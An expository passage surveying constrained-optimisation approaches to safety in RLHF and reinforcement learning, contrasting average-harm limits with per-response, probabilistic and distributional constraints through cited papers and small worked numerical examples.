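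Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that, under a limit on average harm, very safe responses can compensate for unsafe ones. Suppose a response is unsafe if its score is above 0, and a model gives two responses with scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe. The person who receives the unsafe response gains nothing from the extra caution in the other.

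In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, a model already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer. Their method counts negative scores as 0, so in the example the average becomes 2.5. Requiring this average to be 0 prohibits every unsafe response, and the prohibition also applies to almost every component of a mixture. Training with this penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. But Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model with no unsafe responses is extremely difficult, which is why earlier researchers limited the average.

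Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply a safety budget to each response, without retraining the model, in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. As the model generates text, their system tracks the remaining budget and heavily penalises any continuation that uses it up. They prove that a policy with a finite expected cost under an infinite penalty stays within the budget with probability 1. The practical version searches among a limited number of continuations. In tests, 91% of responses were safe with one model and 100% with another.

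The main argument for average limits is that stricter ones can rule out too much. In the one-decision example, prohibiting the costly action reduces the best reward from 0.3 to 0. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example in which the best policy within a budget needs an action that hard safety checks would block. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive budget is the wrong goal where violations are unacceptable, but also reports that existing methods in such settings either violate the constraints or achieve very little of the task.

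Average costs are also easier to estimate than worst-case costs. If 1,000 test runs produce no accident, the probability of an accident could still be about 0.3%, so testing alone can't establish that every run will be safe. The average predicts total harm well when harms are small, numerous and independent, as with separate draws for 1,000 copies. It predicts the total poorly if one event can be catastrophic or if every copy uses the same draw.

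Computation matters less here, because one polynomial-time approximation method can handle limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, and limits that must hold on almost every run. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives such a method. The resulting policy may exceed the limit by a small amount that the user chooses.

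Some safety guarantees cover only the average, though they sound as if they covered each run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds to Safe RLHF a guarantee that, with high probability, the trained model meets the limit on average harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy used during learning has an acceptable expected cost, but states that individual runs may exceed the limit. In both cases, the probability refers to whether training succeeds, so 99% confidence that the average is acceptable doesn't mean that 99% of runs are.

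A limit on the probability of failure is an intermediate option. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply such a limit, but the two are not equivalent. For example, if the expected number of violations is at most 0.05, the probability of any violation is at most 5%. The converse fails because a policy with a 5% chance of 100 violations, and none otherwise, has 5 violations on average.

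Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose comparing the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. For every threshold, the new model's score should be no more likely than the reference model's to exceed it. In their tests, training based on this idea made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, while keeping helpfulness competitive. But their training constraint adds up improvements without subtracting deterioration. If the reference model always scores 5, a model that scores 0 with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1 gets credit for a large improvement, even though its worst responses are far more harmful.

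The exact requirement would exclude that model. If every component of a mixture meets the requirement, so does the mixture, because each threshold sets a limit on a probability. But a mixture can meet it even when one of its components doesn't. Suppose the reference model scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. An even lottery between a policy that always scores 0 and one that always scores 10 has the same distribution, so it meets the requirement at every threshold. Half the time, though, the lottery selects the policy that always scores 10, which doesn't meet the requirement on its own.
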